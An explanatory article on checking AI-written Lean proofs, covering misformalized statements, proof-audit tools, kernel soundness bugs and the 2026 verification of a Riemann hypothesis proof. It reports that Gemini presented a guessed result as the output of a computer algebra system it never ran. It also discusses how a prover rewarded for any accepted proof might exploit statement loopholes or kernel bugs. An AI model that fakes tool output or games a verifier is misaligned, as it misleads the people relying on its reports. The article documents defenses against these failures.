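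Problem 125 shows why they had to. Let A be the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the set of numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The problem, open since 1996, asks whether the sums of a number in A and a number in B have positive density among the whole numbers. "Density" can mean either natural density or lower density. Natural density is the limit, as N grows, of the share of numbers up to N that are such sums. This limit may not exist, because the share can keep rising and falling. Lower density always exists, and is the lowest value that the share keeps returning close to as N grows.

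AlphaProof Nexus first found a proof for natural density, but the intended question was about lower density. A negative answer is easier to prove for natural density, because it is enough to show that the share never settles to a limit, even if it always stays above 10%. For lower density, the share has to come arbitrarily close to 0 again and again. Once the problem specified lower density, the system proved that the answer is still no. Part (i) of problem 741 had a similar ambiguity, which the system exposed in the same way.

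The same thing happened with a problem from a list by Ben Green, a mathematician at Oxford. The system solved it for functions with real values, and Green then explained that he had meant complex values. A numerical search suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the system proved that the counterexample worked. Green could clarify his problem in a message, but Erdős died in 1996, so experts have to infer what he meant in his.

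Tsoukalas and colleagues also used an LLM to write formal versions of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Before attempting a conjecture, the system had to prove that the formal definition of the sequence gave the correct first few terms. A manual review found that 44 of the conjectures it proved (9% of the 492) were correctly formalized and previously unproven. *OEIS Open* (2026), a later study that reuses these statements, describes the risk of misformalization as relatively low for such conjectures because they mostly involve integers and elementary operations. Statements about more complicated objects can depend on long chains of Mathlib definitions, any of which a translator may misunderstand.

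Checking statements only after the AI has solved them saves time, since the experts had to approve nine Erdős statements instead of 353. But the solved statements are the ones most likely to be wrong, because a mistake often makes a hard problem easy. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 statements are faulty, close to the share that *Formal Conjectures* has had to fix, and that the AI can prove or disprove half of the faulty ones. If it also solves 2.5% of the 960 sound ones, it will produce 24 solutions to the intended problems and 20 to something else. Half is a guess, but even if the AI could solve only a tenth of the faulty statements, one solution in seven would be to the wrong problem.

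In *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (Asher, 2026), an online discussion among Lean users, Kevin Barreto recalls pushing for autoformalization in a Google DeepMind project on Erdős problems. He was overruled because of the effort needed to verify the formal statements. The project instead relied on human experts to grade proofs written in ordinary language.

It helps if other people wrote the formal statement before anyone had a proof, because the prover then can't tailor it to the proof. According to *Formal Conjectures*, this was the case for the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. It was also the case for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force, which settles two of the four alternatives in the official description of the Millennium Prize problem. Even so, Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that there is a dispute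 over whether the formal Navier–Stokes statement captures the informal one.

### Szegedy's case for not worrying

Christian Szegedy, who led the team that built the Gauss agent, thinks Kontorovich worries too much. "It doesn't matter if the formalized statements and definitions are wrong!" he told Kontorovich. "Don't you *believe* in mathematics?" He argues that mathematics corrects itself. For example, mathematicians first studied open intervals on the real line, then extended the idea to balls in any space with a notion of distance, and finally found they could define open sets without distance. Even the Poincaré conjecture was not at first stated as mathematicians now understand it.

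Szegedy expects formal mathematics to develop in the same way. People will run into the errors in useful statements and correct them, while errors in useless statements do no harm because nobody builds on them. He concludes that mathematicians don't need to learn Lean and can leave the translation to machines.

Kontorovich respects this view but can't endorse it. He feels he must take personal responsibility for every formal statement, whether a person or a machine translated it. As a warning against trusting AI, he describes how Gemini, Google's LLM, was asked for the genus of a curve, a whole number that measures its complexity. Gemini wrote correct code for a computer algebra system, but a safety setting blocked its access to the system, so it never ran the code. It guessed the result and reported that the genus was one, when it was two. This is a good reason to run Lean oneself, but it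 has little to do with misformalization, since Gemini's code expressed the right question.

Szegedy is right about most of the statements in a large library. `ArchimedeanProperty` would fail the first time someone tried to use it for its main purpose, and Kontorovich uses it to illustrate Szegedy's point. The lemmas inside a long proof are safer still. Lean checks that the final theorem follows from what the lemmas actually state, so a mistranslated lemma can delay the proof but can't make the final theorem false. Someone who only wants to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true doesn't need to read the intermediate theorems in its Lean proof.

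His argument is much weaker for a famous theorem that nobody has yet used. Buzzard and Ellenberg found the gap in Loeffler's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis by thinking about the statement, years before anyone had a proof of it. If a flawed statement appears to settle a well-known question, people may award a prize for it or stop working on the real problem long before anyone tries to build on the result. An AI that searches for any proof Lean will accept makes this more likely, because exploiting a loophole in the statement is often the easiest way to succeed.

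Kontorovich's rule, however, is stricter than necessary. To believe a theorem, readers only need to check its final statement and the definitions it uses, and they can get help with this. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a page that shows the five main theorems exactly as they appear in Lean and explains why they express the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization. Mathematicians who have never used Lean can follow Rubinstein's explanation and compare it with other experts' conclusions.

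An ordinary research paper gets no such attention. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), another discussion among Lean users, Timothy Chow argues that checking a Lean theorem against a lemma in a preprint is considerably harder to do systematically than checking a proof of a famous conjecture. He says that even with a cooperative author, the average referee would find it very hard to make sure that the theorem and the lemma match. The author may be the only person who ever compares them, and Kontorovich's rule is right for that author.

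## Checking that the proof was really verified

In 2025 people from Google DeepMind told Kontorovich how Gemini's guess about the genus of a curve was discovered. Gemini had never run Sage, a computer algebra system, but had presented the guess as Sage's output, so the mathematicians who had asked wondered at first whether they had found a bug in Sage.

The code was correct, so nobody could have found the problem by reading it. The mathematicians noticed only because they already knew the answer, which nobody does for a new theorem. Kontorovich contrasts this with Claude, which calculated 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ by writing a short Python program and actually running it. A user who sees only the final answers can't tell the two cases apart. He concludes that people can't blindly trust an AI that says it has used a verification tool, and that someone else has to run the check.

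### Buzzard's four questions

In November 2026 Buzzard published four questions on Xena to ask when told that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the formal statement? Is the proof valid, or does it rely on a bug in the kernel? He added that for many of OpenAI's October papers nobody had yet answered all four, though he had no reason to expect bad news.

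Even comparing the statements can reveal a mismatch. Buzzard found that, of the roughly 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, and OpenAI had never said otherwise.

Other statements are hard to read because they depend on so many definitions. Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If one definition described the wrong group, the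 list would probably be incomplete and the theorem false.

When the code is compiled, Lean processes every file and reports any errors. Rute observes that many AI-written proofs of famous problems don't compile. Buzzard compiles AI-written code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of his computer, because the code could in theory delete his files. When he tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem this way, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

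Code that compiles may still contain a `sorry`, or assume something it should have proved. A one-line command finds both:

```
#print axioms riemannHypothesis
```

Lean then lists every axiom the theorem uses, directly or through its lemmas. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three. `propext` makes equivalent statements equal, `Classical.choice` is a form of the axiom of choice, and `Quot.sound` lets users treat equivalent objects as equal. A `sorry` anywhere in the argument appears as another axiom, `sorryAx`. Rute could accept an extra axiom that states an important earlier result too hard to verify in Lean, but he thinks each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

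Someone could also redefine a term in a project so that its theorem looks right but means something else. A tool called `comparator` guards against this. Someone writes the intended statement in a short "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and uses `sorry` in place of the proof. The tool then checks that the project proves exactly this statement, with the same definitions and only the permitted axioms. A reader has to understand the challenge file but can ignore how the project presents its theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends `comparator` for any proof that might be malicious, and it treats all unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious.

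To check that the proof is valid, users export it and give it to several kernels. Lean runs parts of a project's code while compiling it, so hostile code could in principle interfere with the check. An export is only data, so nothing in it runs. If different people wrote the kernels in different programming languages, an invalid proof would have to exploit a bug in every kernel to pass.

### Bugs in the kernel

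That precaution became more important in summer 2026, when people using AI found several soundness bugs in Lean's kernel. A soundness bug can make a kernel accept an invalid proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike of such discoveries, including bugs in other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. Lean's developers fixed the kernel bugs and published two postmortems in August.

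Breitner, who works on Lean, has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug unless somebody asked it to. The worry is still reasonable because a model rewarded for every proof Lean accepts might learn to produce fake ones, which a mathematician who wants to understand a theorem has no reason to do.

De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four kernels besides the official one, and that a single command checks a project with all of them. Two of the four, nanoda and lean4lean, already existed. Claude wrote a third, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, and also proved it consistent. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory; that is, one can interpret every definition as a set in a way that makes all the accepted theorems true. No model makes 0 = 1 true, so con-leche's algorithm can never accept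 a proof of it. The kernel is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

This reduces what we have to trust but doesn't eliminate it. The consistency proof assumes that the set theory behind it is consistent. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that translating a type theory like Lean's into sets requires the usual axioms plus a hierarchy of inaccessible cardinals, infinite sets so large that the usual axioms can't prove they exist. The official kernel checked the consistency proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a mistake through.

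A correct algorithm can also misbehave because of a bug in the compiler that turns it into a working program, or in the runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. To guard against this, the fourth kernel, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into the language Rust, with a proof that it follows the same algorithm. The same bug is unlikely to exist in both languages' compilers. Finally, if the export program garbled the challenge file, every kernel would check the wrong theorem.

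### Objections to trusting the check

Some mathematicians do not trust AI-written Lean code. OpenAI announced in October that the Partition Principle does not imply the axiom of choice. The set theorist Asaf Karagila, who is well known for his interest in this question, was unimpressed by the paper and said that he had not read the Lean proof and did not intend to (Karagila 2026, *Blog posts from 2026*). Some readers dismissed his other criticisms for this reason, and he replied with a post titled *Why I don't trust Lean code from AI*.

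It is sensible to distrust the code, as Lean's own documentation recommends. `comparator` and the independent kernels are built to check code that nobody trusts, so a sceptic can find out whether the proof is valid without reading it. Somebody still has to read the formal statement and its definitions. For a theorem about what set theory can't prove, the definitions may be long because they have to describe set theory inside Lean, and a set theorist is the right person to judge them.

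Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, raises a different difficulty in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes theorems Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". By a sceptic's standard, he does not know OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

He is right that people who haven't run the check are relying on those who have. But they can run it themselves, which they can't do with a referee's opinion. His standard would also rule out much of what mathematicians cite. Kontorovich writes that in graduate school he was allowed to quote one result, Deligne's theorem on the Weil conjectures, without knowing its proof. He still feels responsible for understanding every theorem he cites, and compares this to requiring engineers to mine their own metal. He hopes formal statements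 will let mathematicians use one another's theorems as engineers use standard components.

A written paper can contain a mistake even when its theorem is true and the Lean proof released with it is valid, because Lean checks only the code. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who showed that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one.

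### The Riemann hypothesis in 21 hours

Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a paper to compare it with. The release, on November 20, 2026, consisted of 175,187 Lean files containing about 17 million lines. They prove the hypothesis and its generalization to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that help to count primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that he had tried to have Claude write out the argument for human readers, which produced more than 250,000 pages that he did not share. He admitted that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the proof.

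The formal statement was already settled, because he had proved Mathlib's own definition of the hypothesis. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded the other checks as he ran them that day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology:

| Finished (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| about 18:17 | Replay every file through Lean's kernel | All accepted |
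| 19:05 | nanoda, on the exported proof | Accepted after 28 minutes |
| 21:19 | con-leche, on the exported proof | Accepted after 3 minutes |
| 21:19 | con-leche, comparison with the challenge file | All five main theorems match |
| about 21:55 | lean4lean, on every compiled file | All accepted |

The theorems used only the three standard axioms. Sutherland also confirmed that the project's 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had altered a definition in Mathlib.

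The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof, and Sutherland had to use a newer version of con-leche. Five files exceeded lean4lean's limit on the number of steps and passed once he raised it. In both cases the checker had stopped without finding an error. When he updated his page at 22:05, `comparator` and the official kernel's check of the export were still running.

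Rubinstein reported the next day that his own compilation, axiom list, kernel replay and nanoda check had finished without errors at the University of Waterloo. At 13:55 UTC, about 21 hours after Sutherland's compilation finished, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file, `comparator` and con-leche had confirmed the statement, and the official kernel and several independent kernels had accepted the export.

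Claude was involved in nearly all of this. It helped find the proof and wrote con-leche, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run their checks. But mathematicians have more to go on than Claude's report that everything passed. With only that, they would be in the position of those who asked Gemini about the curve. Sutherland published his logs and the exported proof, with digital fingerprints that reveal any change to the files, and Rubinstein published his scripts. Anyone with a large enough server can repeat the con-leche check in under four minutes, and other people wrote nanoda and lean4lean.

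Torres recounts that on the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. Some eight hours after posting it, Vakil wrote that several readers, helped by AI models, had pointed out problems in the argument. Alpöge's proof was far longer and harder to read, yet experts could be confident in it within a day.

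### Verified before anyone understood it

In *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023), Kontorovich imagined two ways for AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though both seemed to him "distant science fiction". One was a dense, incomprehensible proof a million lines long. He called this a "nightmare scenario" in which people like him would spend the rest of their lives trying to understand it. The other was a beautiful, perfectly clear proof, but he wasn't sure this would be any better, since it might put him out of business.

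In 2025 he expected the problem to remain formidable for AI, and that view was still easy to defend the following summer. In August 2026 Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had made progress on it. Three months later Alpöge and Claude realized the first of his two scenarios, at 17 times the length he had imagined.

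The notes also say that in the medium term, Kontorovich wanted a mathematician to be able to ask a question in ordinary language and have an LLM work with Lean to return an explanation and a formal certificate that the argument was valid. Alpöge's release included the certificate but not the explanation. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked the result the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results announced that day and expected digesting it to take some time. The proof seemed to him to draw on the full power of the modern Langlands program, which connects number theory with symmetry and analysis.

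In a footnote, Kontorovich had wondered whether his nightmare was unreasonable, because another AI might digest the proof and explain it. This began to happen within days. By November 22, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft, written with Claude and two other AI systems and meant to explain the argument in the style of classical analytic number theory. The draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A reader can follow the outline but still has to rely on the Lean code for the hardest parts.

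On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a rewritten Lean proof of the same five theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/220 the length of the original, and a more readable edition has 300,000. Rubinstein checked the compact edition with six kernels, and all of them accepted it. The compact edition is much shorter than the million lines Kontorovich had dreaded, but a short formal proof can still be hard to understand.

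### Software and other AI outputs

Kontorovich suggests that formal systems might become a model for careful reasoning outside mathematics, in fields where precision matters and people build on earlier work. Software is the obvious place to start, because Lean is also a programming language. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from the language C into Lean early in 2026. The new version passed zlib's tests, and the AI then proved a theorem about it. In simplified notation, the theorem is:

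```
decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
```

For any data smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes) and any compression setting, compressing and then decompressing the data succeeds and returns exactly the original. The theorem covers all of these inputs, whereas tests can try only some of them.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the compressed data is any smaller. A compressor that copied its input would satisfy the same equation if the decompressor copied it back. The theorem also doesn't cover speed, damaged files, or files that other programs have compressed. It applies to the Lean translation, so the original C code could still have bugs. The guarantee also depends on the software that runs the translation. In *who watches the watchers*, a programmer describes testing a verified version of zlib with automatically generated inputs and finding a memory error in Lean's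 runtime.

Someone who cares about these other properties has to state them as theorems too, which is sometimes easy. De Moura wrote a three-line program that applies a function to every item in a tree of data, then asked an AI for a version that works differently inside and a proof that the two always give the same result. The AI wrote 70 lines without supervision. De Moura's program served as the specification, the precise description of what the new one had to do.

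*Asking the Right Question* (2026) recommends this approach for supervising AI systems whose arguments are too difficult for experts to review. People would check that the formal statement matches what they meant, and software would check the proof. But most requests to an AI have no formal statement to check. Someone who asks for a fair summary of a report or for advice about a job offer can't specify in Lean what would make the answer good.

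Part of a request may be precise enough for a proof. A hospital manager who asks an AI to write a program that schedules nurses could require a proof that the program never gives anyone two shifts in a row. The manager would still need to ask the nurses whether the schedule was fair.
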